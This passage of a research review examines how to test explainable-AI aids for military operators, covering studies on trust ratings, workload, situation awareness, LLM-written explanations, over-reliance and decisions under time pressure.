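*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with a more military task, and its results seem at first to repeat the finding. Fifty-seven people with some knowledge of AI audited 20 alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The software was right on 14 alerts and wrong on six. Participants judged the alerts before and after using a dashboard, a language-model chat or neither. The researchers chose alerts on which the software was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence,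 so that nobody could succeed by following its stated confidence. Testers could usefully choose test cases the same way.

Many of the results Nguyen and colleagues report match those in He and colleagues' loan study, which they do not cite. The means, standard deviations and test statistics for agreement, switching and both relative measures are the same, to two decimal places, as those for the loan study's control, dashboard and language-model groups. Two of the three accuracy means differ, but the test statistic for accuracy is identical. The loan study's test statistics come from comparing five groups totalling 306 people, so a separate experiment with three groups and 57 people would practically never reproduce them all. Unless Nguyen and colleagues can explain the match, their figures are not evidence about drone operators.

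### Trust ratings and the use of automation

Questionnaires are quick, and testers often use trust ratings as a substitute for measuring reliance. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested this substitution in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* with 17 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. Each flew four simulated trials of about five minutes while handling four tasks at once: monitoring systems, answering radio calls, tracking a target and managing resources. Automation that was 70% or 90% reliable could take over any of the tasks. The aviators rated their general readiness to trust automation before the trials and their trust in this system after each one.

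People with a trusting disposition gave the system higher ratings. Neither disposition nor ratings predicted how long they left the automation on, how often they switched it on unprompted, or whether they accepted when the system offered to take over. The type of task and the workload mattered more. Aviators handed over tracking and resource management most often, and accepted more offers when they rated their workload higher.

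The experiment had only 17 participants, so it could have missed a weak link between trust and use. It also included no explanations, and the aviators decided whether to hand over a whole job, which differs from judging one piece of advice. Still, it shows that testers can't assume a higher trust score means more use. More use wouldn't mean better reliance either, because the aviators used 70% reliable automation about as much as 90% reliable automation.

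Ratings can even move in the wrong direction, as they did in the food experiments. In an exploratory analysis of the loan study, people who reported more trust and better understanding tended to over-rely more.

### Understanding

The usual way to test understanding is to show people a new case and ask them what the AI will do. A developer who wants operators to know where an aid is weak has good reason to use this test, but it has two problems.

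First, anyone who knows the subject can score well without understanding the AI. An expert who identified every track correctly, and assumed the aid would do the same, would correctly predict its label on 80% of the tracks in the example, but on none of the 40 it got wrong. The tester should therefore score predictions separately on the tracks the aid gets wrong, and compare the scores with those of people who have never seen an explanation.

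Secondly, people may learn to predict the AI without learning to do the job. Turek, in *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*, describes an aid that detects a collapsed lung in medical images and explains itself with examples. Radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could diagnose the condition. Being able to predict the algorithm may help someone decide whether to install the aid, but patients need a correct diagnosis. Asking for a prediction may also change how people use the explanation, as in the food experiments, so these questions should come after the main task and use new cases.

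Another approach is to ask people which inputs most influenced the AI's advice and compare their answers with a calculation from the model. He et al. used this test with loans. People who had used the language model scored significantly worse than those who had used the other explanation tools, but did not rate their explanations significantly lower. For radar tracks, the tester might ask which counted for more, a missing transponder reply or a steep descent, and what change would have reversed the label.

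### Workload

The best-known workload questionnaire is NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, usually on scales from 0 to 100. In the full version they also compare the six in pairs, 15 comparisons in all, and choose the one that contributed more to their workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times they chose it:

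workload = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Many testers skip the comparisons and take a plain average. With or without the comparisons, the overall score can hide changes in the individual scales. If an explanation adds 15 points to an operator's mental demand and removes 15 from her frustration, the plain average stays the same, so testers should report all six scales. The questionnaire also depends on memory. A rating for a whole hour may not reflect the 20 seconds when three tracks arrived together and the operator stopped reading the explanations. In the US Army study, the simulator prompted aviators to rate their workload several times within each trial, which reduces this problem but interrupts the work. In that study, greater use of automation was associated with higher task scores but not with lower workload ratings, perhaps because the aviators still had to monitor the automation.

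A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. The operator identifies tracks and also presses a key whenever she hears a certain call sign. If she misses more call signs when explanations are on the screen, the explanations have taken up some of her attention. This only works if her performance on the tracks stays constant, since she could otherwise keep up with the call signs by neglecting the tracks. The extra task also adds workload, which testers can limit by using a task the crew already performs, such as answering the radio.

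Eye and heart measurements don't interrupt the operator. With mental effort, pupils widen and the time between heartbeats tends to vary less. But pupils also respond to screen brightness, and the heart responds to fear, exercise and coffee. Ranes and colleagues required participants to go 16 hours without caffeine and recorded both signals, but did not analyse them in their report. They regard such signals as closer to a measure of stress than of trust. In a simulated attack, it will be hard to tell whether an explanation or the attack raised an operator's pulse.

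The simplest eye measurement, whether the operator looked at the explanation before she decided, may also be the most useful for explanation tools. A finding of "no effect" means something different if she looked at the explanation on only one track in five than if she read every line.

### Situation awareness

The standard test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in the 1980s. The tester freezes the simulator at moments that the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and asks short questions. The computer then compares her answers with the true state of the simulation. Questions for an air-defence operator could cover all three levels:

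- Perception: where is the track nearest to the post?
- Comprehension: which of the tracks on the screen are hostile?
- Projection: which track will come within missile range next?

Some questions should concern things the explanation leaves out, such as the friendly patrol due back from the north. An operator who reads the reasons for every label may know more about the labelled tracks but less about everything else, and testers would detect that loss only by asking about the rest.

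SAGAT needs a simulator that the tester can stop, so it doesn't suit a live exercise. Frequent freezes give operators a rest and may teach them to memorise whatever the questions cover. The answers also depend on memory, whereas a competent operator may just know where to look. Testers can instead ask a question over the radio while the screens stay on, and time the answer. This measures how quickly the operator can find the information, but adds to the operator's work.

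### Results

The unit cares about what happens to its people, to friendly aircraft and to the attackers. In the example, suppose the four extra wrong labels accepted with explanations were all friendly aircraft labelled hostile, and the four extra right labels were all hostile drones that the other group let through. Accuracy is 83% in both groups, but the explanation group has stopped four more drones and fired on four more friendly aircraft. If the unit counts firing on a friendly aircraft as five times as serious as letting a drone through, the explanation makes the result worse by 4 × 5 − 4 × 1 = 16 points. The unit should set such weights before anyone sees the data, and the tester should then check whether other reasonable weights lead to the same conclusion. Here the explanation gives a worse result whenever firing on a friendly aircraft is weighted more heavily than letting a drone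 through.

The results should also include response time, measured from when the label appears to when the operator decides. Tracks she never decided on must count, because otherwise a tool that causes her to miss the hardest tracks will seem to speed her up. If explanations add half a second to most tracks and 12 seconds to a few, the median alone can hide the long delays, but the 95th percentile will show them.

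### Decisions with no agreed right answer

A tester can mark every label of a track right or wrong, because the track is either hostile or not. Other military decisions have no agreed correct answer, such as which patient a medic with several casualties and little equipment should treat first. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) points out that experts disagree about such cases.

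DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on this problem in a programme called In the Moment. As Turek describes the underlying idea, a tester gives the same scenarios to a reference group of decision-makers and to the one under test, which may be a person, an AI system or the two together. The tester uses the answers to rate each of them on a few attributes, then scores how closely the one under test matches the spread of the reference group, so no single answer has to be correct.

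A tester could use this to evaluate an explanation tool. One of the programme's attributes concerns whether a medic keeps treating the patients in front of her or leaves to search for others. Suppose experienced medics leave in 8 to 12 of 20 scenarios. Suppose also that one medic leaves 10 times when working alone, 11 times with an AI's advice, and 17 times when the advice comes with an explanation. None of the 17 decisions is wrong by itself, but the explanation has moved her away from her own priorities and outside the range of her experienced colleagues.

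In the Moment has so far used the scores to study a different question, whether people will hand decisions to an AI that shares their priorities. Turek (2024) defines trust for this purpose as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports the latest results, from tests with 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers measured each person's priorities, then showed them triage decisions by AI systems that matched those priorities to different degrees.

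People gave higher trust ratings to systems whose decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was about 0.22, which accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between a system adjusted to match their priorities and an unadjusted one, they chose the adjusted one 85% of the time. Both options were AI systems, so this figure doesn't measure how often they would rather have decided for themselves. McVay and colleagues also report that the medics' measured priorities predicted how they treated casualties in a freer virtual-reality exercise, which is some evidence that these priorities describe real behaviour.

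These findings are compatible with the US Army study, in which trust ratings did not predict behaviour. The medics stated a preference after reviewing decisions, whereas the aviators switched automation on and off while they worked. A test of delegation under combat conditions would have to record what medics do while casualties are waiting.

British researchers repeated the approach in October 2025, first with desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, gives no results yet. Participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" whose decisions they had reviewed was an AI. Hiding this keeps general opinions about AI out of the ratings, but medics in service will know that they are dealing with a machine. The American programme began a second phase in April 2025 that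 extends the method beyond medicine to cybersecurity, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors.

Agreement with experienced people doesn't make a decision acceptable. Another of the programme's attributes is how far a medic favours casualties from her own unit. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded person before another. A medic who favours her own side might well trust an AI that does the same, and a reference group with that bias would score both highly. Testers should therefore rule out unlawful choices first, then score the rest on agreement.

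## What quick, low-stakes studies have shown

Most researchers who publish explanation methods report no test with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They read the 253 whose title or abstract suggested a test with people and found that 128 had run one, or 0.7% of all the papers.

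The true share is probably higher. The search looked for words such as "user" or "human" just before "test", "trial", "feedback" and a few others, so it could miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues note that even if the share were ten times higher, it would be only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five evaluated its method with users.

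Many of the 128 tests were weak. Thirteen papers did not give the number of participants, and some tests used only two or three experts. Many recruited students to judge tools meant for pilots, doctors or security analysts. Many asked only whether people found the method explainable, or compared its explanations with obviously worse ones. The experiments in the rest of this section are better than most, but in nearly all of them participants had one task, enough time and little at stake.

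### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA's programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, produced one of the larger sets of human tests. Turek puts the total at 12,700 participants. About 10,800 of them, or 85%, did an experiment with nobody monitoring them, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs. A researcher guided the other 1,900, in person or by video call.

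Turek concludes from these studies that people preferred AI systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need the help. Turek also concludes that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases, but that the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review covering 20 papers on explainability, supports this last point, reporting that several types of explanation shown together increased mental load.

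Turek's summary gives no effect sizes, so a tester can't use it to determine how hard a task must be or how much effort is too much. The lesson about AI errors would matter most to an air-defence crew, but it is the least well supported, because in several of the experiments below, explanations made people accept more wrong advice.

One DARPA-funded experiment produced mixed results. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe a simple strategy game in which an AI-controlled tank chose which of four areas to attack. The 124 participants watched it make 14 decisions in a two-hour session. One group saw no explanations, a second saw a map of what the AI was attending to, a third saw bars showing the rewards it expected from each choice, and a fourth saw both the map and the bars.

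Only the group with both explanations described the AI's reasoning significantly better than the group with none. The bars helped participants predict the next move more than the map did, but success varied widely from one decision to the next in every group, and nobody seemed to improve with practice. The experiment measured understanding, so it can't show whether either explanation would have helped people reject a bad move. In later work, Dodge and colleagues kept the explanations the same and gave some participants a set procedure for reviewing each decision. Those participants reported about twice as many problems with the AI than the others did (an average of 13.2, against 6.3), and a larger share of their reports were correct.

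### Experiments in which explanations helped

The best evidence that explanations help comes from people doing familiar work. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked 48 Siemens factory workers to find defects in pictures of 200 circuit boards, and 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. An AI gave each image a score from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen participants also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that led to the score.

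Only 14% of the images had a defect or lesion, so someone who passed every image would have been right 86% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of normal images passed and the share of abnormal images caught.

| Measure | Factory: score only | Factory: with heatmap | Radiology: score only | Radiology: with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
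| Right advice accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Typical time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |

The heatmap improved balanced accuracy in both jobs without slowing either group down. The factory workers became much better at telling right advice from wrong. Applying the signal detection formulas to these averages gives them a d′ of about 2.6 without heatmaps and 4.1 with them, while *c* hardly changes (−0.21 and −0.17). The radiologists gained mostly by accepting the AI's advice more readily, which helped because the advice was usually right. Their d′ rises only from 0.8 to 0.9, while *c* goes from −0.20 to −0.45.

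The rejection rates need to be read with caution. The accuracy Senoner and colleagues report for the AI alone implies that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. One unusually clear or misleading heatmap among those images could have shifted the result noticeably.

Factory workers had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board, and typically used half that time. Six of the original 56 did not finish, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis, but the conclusion held when they were included. A combat test should include operators who do not finish and count tracks that an operator never decided on.

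The uninhabited-vehicle experiment also found a benefit. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each judged 200 recommendations, a quarter of them wrong. With the fuller display, they accepted more of the right recommendations, decided faster and reported less workload. They got better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones (d′) but also became more inclined to agree (criterion), and they did not reject more of the wrong ones. If this held for an air-defence crew, the fuller display would help them stop more hostile aircraft but would not make them less likely to fire on friendly ones.

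Telling participants how confident the aid was had no overall effect. Advice marked "highly confident" was right about 90% of the time, and advice marked "somewhat confident" about 60%. Participants rejected more of the less confident advice, but they rejected good recommendations along with bad ones. Because even the less confident advice was usually right, anyone who couldn't tell which recommendations were wrong did best by accepting them all.

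The same paper cites a 2006 experiment on aircraft icing in which confidence information did make pilots less prone to over-reliance. Low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting all of it was a good strategy. A confidence display is more likely to help when low confidence changes what the operator should do, which also depends on the harm from each kind of error. If firing on a friendly aircraft is five times as bad as letting a hostile one through, an operator with no other information should fire only when the "hostile" label is more than 83% likely to be right. Under that rule, she would fire at 90% but not at 60%.

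*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) also reports that explanations improved performance, in a much larger experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 4,302 online participants to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal with no AI, with the AI's prediction, or with the prediction and an explanation.

### Experiments in which they did not

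Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, set out to study trust but found that many participants had barely looked at the explanations. The 283 people in their analysis used records of grades, background and debts to predict which university students would drop out. For each of 15 students, they chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and chose again. The AI was right about 11 of them. One group saw no explanation, while the others saw how much each fact had counted toward the AI's suggestion, shown as highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or text.

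The researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling readers to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who received it, 87% missed it. But the instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice, and people spent only about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them. The result is good evidence that people skip explanations they see no need for, but not that they would ignore one attached to advice they disputed.

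In a study by Spillner and colleagues, participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Text explanations increased switching the most, raising the odds to about 6.5 times those with no explanation. Among people with no previous experience of AI, the text led to a switch in 77% of cases when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so it gave them almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. The figures for people with experience were 51% and 37%. These subgroup figures are descriptive and come from an analysis that was not planned in advance. Overall accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, roughly what participants would have scored by accepting every suggestion.

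*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also found no evidence that explanations improved reliance. It compared advice alone with advice explained by highlighted features, similar examples, or both.

An average effect of zero can hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, a task related to their work but outside their training. Seeing the AI's estimates cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7, and adding explanations did not reduce it significantly further. Some clinicians improved with the explanations and others got worse, and those who found them helpful tended to be the ones who improved. The AI's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by adopting its estimates unchanged.

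Some null results come from experiments too small to detect a modest benefit. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence went up. Judging from the published test statistics, only about 27 people took part. Everyone saw the AI's answer before the explanation, so they had already reconsidered once and may have been reluctant to do so again.

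### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now produce a fluent justification for almost any recommendation. Early experiments suggest that people find these justifications convincing even when the recommendation is wrong.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions shown alone with predictions accompanied by a language model's written explanation, including one version designed to be extremely persuasive. Participants relied on the AI more when they had the explanations, but much of the increase came on trials where the prediction was wrong. Their accuracy did not change meaningfully, and the extremely persuasive version made them much slower.

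In another experiment, evaluators screened real entries to a social-impact competition run through MIT Solve. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that recommendations alone improved their decisions, while narrative explanations made them follow the AI more and challenge its mistakes less, without improving outcomes. This is a trade-press account without effect sizes, so it deserves less weight. It does agree with the loan study, in which people who used a language-model chat rarely kept a correct first answer when the AI contradicted it.

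None of these experiments tested short text that an operator could compare directly with the data. If a language model writes "no transponder reply since 14:02", she can look that up, whereas a paragraph on why the track's overall behaviour suggests hostile intent is much longer and may contain nothing she can check.

### What the pooled results show

The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is the difference in standard deviations), but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either result.

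The results varied far more than chance would produce, so the average is a poor guide to any one tool. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination was worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used an AI with 73% accuracy on two tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by always accepting its answer. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's advice.

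*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles, compared explained advice with advice alone across 7,706 participants. On average, adding explanations improved performance only slightly. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, which suggests that the real benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

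The design of these experiments may have limited how much explanations helped. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the Vaccaro study. Participants typically made 30 decisions in one session, without practice, and never found out whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

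Feedback could plausibly help, because people need to see outcomes to learn which reasons tend to accompany mistakes. But none of the 74 papers reported an experiment that varied feedback, and the papers that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. A later version of the analysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, describes the evidence as tentative and calls for such experiments. Feedback is not enough by itself, since the students in the uninhabited-vehicle experiment learned the right answer after every mission and still rejected no more wrong advice with the fuller display than without it.

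### The cost of checking advice

The best current account of these mixed results is that an explanation helps when it makes advice easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a correct answer, and accept the advice if checking isn't worth the effort.

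Their experiments varied effort and reward separately. When the task was harder to do without an explanation, people used the explanation and over-relied less than people who saw only the AI's prediction. When the explanation itself was harder to understand, people used it less and over-relied more. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned a bonus. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, go further, arguing that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the advice, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation looks like.

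In the track-identification example, suppose an operator thinks that one label in ten is wrong and that a check will always reveal the mistake. Checking the second screen takes her eight seconds per track, so she expects to spend 80 seconds for each wrong label she catches. If the reasons beside the label let her check it in two seconds, that falls to 20 seconds. If she is willing to spend up to 40 seconds to catch a wrong label, she will check with the explanation but not without it.

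The same explanation can also discourage checking. If the reasons sound so convincing that she now expects only one label in 50 to be wrong, finding each error will seem to take 100 seconds, and she will stop looking. An explanation she can't verify only discourages checking, because it makes the advice more believable without making it faster to check.

Several of the results fit this account. A factory worker could compare the spot the heatmap marked with a reference picture of a sound board and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist looking at a marked spot still had to decide whether a faint shadow was a lesion, and a heatmap is less likely to help with a lesion that the AI has missed. In the dropout study, people could not work out whether a particular student would leave from knowing that unpaid tuition counted heavily in the prediction. Persuasive prose takes longer to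 read and often contains nothing to check. In the bird task, people could judge the advice with little effort from their own knowledge, and people and AI together did better than either alone, which did not happen with hotel reviews.

The uninhabited-vehicle experiment is harder to explain. Over-reliance did not fall with the fuller display, even though the display contained the evidence of each mistake and people worked faster with it, so checking should have taken less effort. One possible reason is that many of the aid's mistakes were omissions. To notice that the aid had ignored rain on the route, a participant had to see the rain symbol on the map and then notice that rain was missing from the graph. The display made the calculation easy to follow, but participants still had to look for missing factors themselves.

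The main weakness of this account is that the last explanation, like most of those above, came after the result was known. Someone who already knows that a tool failed can usually find a reason why its advice was hard to check. A tester can avoid this by measuring how hard the advice is to check before running the main experiment. For the radar aid, the tester could have a few operators judge whether labels were right or wrong, with and without the line of reasons, and record their times and mistakes. If operators who are trying to check are no faster and catch no more errors with the line, then on this account it will not reduce over-reliance in the full test.

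### Using quick studies to prepare a military test

Quick studies suit this kind of preparation because simulator time with trained crews is too scarce to use for it. A tester with three possible layouts for the reasons beside a track could try them on a few hundred online volunteers in a day or two, using a simplified task in which they still accept or reject each label. The study could show that one layout takes too long to read, or that people overlook the words "no transponder reply" at the end of the line.

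If volunteers with plenty of time can't use an explanation to find the aid's mistakes, the format is a poor candidate for operators with less time, unless it depends on expert knowledge the volunteers lack. But if the explanation adds nothing because volunteers already check every label without it, the result may not carry over to operators who are too busy to check. The tester can tell these cases apart by counting how many wrong labels were caught by the group that saw the aid's advice without explanations. If that group caught nearly all of them, the task was too easy to show a benefit, and the tester should make it harder before rejecting the tool.

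## Testing under time pressure

In most of the experiments described so far, people could study an explanation for as long as they liked. An air-defence operator might have only ten seconds for a track, so an experiment has to impose that deadline to test whether the explanation would still help her.

### How a deadline can defeat an explanation

The simplest failure is that the operator doesn't read the explanation, and people skip explanations even without time pressure. In the dropout study, about half of the final decisions took less than six seconds, and Spillner and colleagues found that people spent under five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. Compared with a bare suggestion, highlighting in the data table roughly doubled the time people took over their final answer, a bar chart tripled it and text quadrupled it, so a deadline is likely to hurt text most. Quick answers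 were not necessarily careless. Final answers given within two seconds were right 75% of the time, against 67% for those that took over 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on the hard cases.

An operator may also read the explanation instead of checking the evidence. Suppose she needs two seconds to read "steep descent; no transponder reply; off airline route" and eight to check the evidence on a second screen. With 15 seconds she can do both, but with five she can only read the explanation. If the aid has misread the route data, the explanation repeats the mistake, and she has no time to check the screen that would have revealed it.

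The third danger is anchoring, the tendency of a first piece of information to pull later judgements towards it. People start from the anchor and adjust away from it by thinking. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, argue that an AI recommendation works as an anchor and that hurried people stop adjusting too soon. This can happen when the AI gives only a label, without an explanation. An explanation might give the operator a reason to adjust away from the label, or it might make the label harder to doubt.

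A tester who records where operators look can tell these failures apart.

| Failure | Likely result under a short deadline |
|---|---|
| Explanation not read | Operators rarely look at the explanation, and over-rely about as much as with advice only |
| Explanation read in place of the evidence | Operators look at the explanation but less often at the second screen, and over-rely more than with advice only |
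| Advice acts as an anchor | Over-reliance rises with or without an explanation, especially if the label appears before operators have examined the track |

### Experiments that varied both explanation and deadline

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people the same kind of task as in the uninhabited-vehicle experiment, with either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With less time, people used the aid's advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. A more transparent display helped them use the advice more accurately and raised their ratings of trust and usability, but it did not reduce the harm from the shorter deadline.

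Transparency can still help when time is short, even if it doesn't reduce the accuracy lost to a tighter deadline. Suppose that accuracy with the basic display falls from 80% at 25 seconds to 70% at 12. If accuracy with the fuller display falls from 88% to 78%, the loss is the same, but people are still eight percentage points more accurate with the fuller display at either deadline. If it falls from 88% to 70%, the fuller display no longer helps at 12 seconds. Tatasciore and Loft's result resembles the first case, so it supports giving hurried operators the fuller display. However, they tested deadlines only down to 12 seconds, and people may not be able to use the same display in five.

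The second pattern appeared in an experiment on fake hotel reviews. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) randomly assigned 302 online workers to see an AI's advice alone, with highlighted words, or with a short justification by ChatGPT. Each worker judged 24 reviews, and the AI was wrong about half of them. For eight of the reviews, a correct answer earned a bonus only if it came within 30 seconds. Without a time limit, the written justifications improved both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. With the limit, both measures fell significantly and the benefit disappeared.

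The visible timer made the workers rush even though they had enough time. They took about 20 seconds per review with the limit, which left ten to spare, and 30 without it. Haduong and Smith conclude that these workers relied more on the AI, and one worker reported doing so. But relying more on all advice, right or wrong, would have raised relative AI reliance, the rate at which people switch to correct advice. That rate also fell, so the workers as a group seem to have become worse at judging when to switch.

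ChatGPT could also have written a justification for either label on the same review. Surprisingly, such text helped people tell right advice from wrong, but the finding needs repeating before a designer relies on it. The fuller vehicle display, by contrast, showed factors that people could compare with the map. Explanations that people can check may remain more useful under a deadline, but no experiment has yet compared the two kinds at several deadlines.

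### Whether the advice comes first

Swaroop and colleagues gave people logic puzzles in which they treated sick aliens, using a set of rules to match symptoms to medicines. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Each recommendation came with an intermediate symptom that supported it, which people could check against the rules. Some participants saw this advice immediately, while others gave their own answer first. Under time pressure, a timer counted down from 60 seconds for each patient, turned red at zero and kept counting.

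In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without timers. Choosing a second-best medicine earned half a point for accuracy, but accepting one also counted as over-reliance.

| Condition | Accuracy: no timer | Accuracy: timer | Time per patient: no timer | Time per patient: timer | Over-reliance: no timer | Over-reliance: timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
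| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 s | 44 s | – | – |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 s | 41 s | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 s | 55 s | 36% | 44% |

When advice came first, the timers raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008) but lowered accuracy by only three. People without AI lost 15 points of accuracy, so the advice did in a sense protect people from time pressure, but those who received it also accepted many more of the AI's mistakes. A tester who measured only accuracy would have missed the rise in over-reliance.

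Over-reliance rose even though the explanations were easy to check. But nobody saw advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations limited the rise or added to it. The participants were online volunteers who knew nothing about the aliens beyond what was on the screen, whereas a trained operator can recognise a familiar pattern at a glance.

Time pressure can instead reduce reliance on AI when people have already committed to an answer. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people spatial-reasoning and counting tasks. They separately shortened the time for giving a first answer and the time for weighing the AI's suggestion afterwards. The effect of shortening the first phase depended on the task, but people followed the AI less often when the second phase was shorter.

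These results fit together if hurried people tend to keep whatever answer they already have. An operator who sees the aid's "hostile" label first and runs out of time is left with that answer, while one who has already decided "not hostile" is left with her own, right or wrong. A tester should therefore limit time in the same phase where operators are short of it in service. If the label appears together with the track in service, a test in which crews classify the track first and then have five seconds to reconsider could even show an effect in the wrong direction.

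*Offloading Score* (2026) nevertheless assumes that people show more reliance when they have less time. It tests its new measure of reliance by giving programmers either one hour or four, and treats the measure as valid only if it shows more reliance in the shorter time. Cao and colleagues' results make that test risky. It would be better to vary both when help arrives and how much time people have, as *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) does with language models.

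### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Few studies in this area test experts under a deadline. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) first reported the main example, an experiment with 28 pathology staff, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI also marked the cells it had detected and showed typical examples. Both times, participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

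Rosbach and colleagues counted a reversal when an expert first put an image on the correct side of a 25% threshold, then moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Reversals occurred in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) in each condition, with and without the countdown. But the average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. The researchers conclude that time pressure made the experts' mistakes worse but not more frequent.

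Both halves of that conclusion are uncertain. If the estimates are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in how often reversals occurred runs from about four points fewer to four points more, so the countdown could have increased their frequency by more than half. The difference in average error was 8.4 points, with an interval of roughly −4 to 21. Rosbach and colleagues present these figures as descriptive and did not test them.

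The evidence that experts gave more weight to the AI under time pressure is firmer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a statistical model of the final estimates gives the AI's figure a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own earlier estimate falls from 0.57 to 0.50. A direct measure of how far experts moved towards the advice also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). A third analysis, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), found that without the countdown, experts who had made a mistake were more receptive to advice that repeated it. The countdown weakened this tendency, so hurried experts followed the AI more but were less selective about when they did so.

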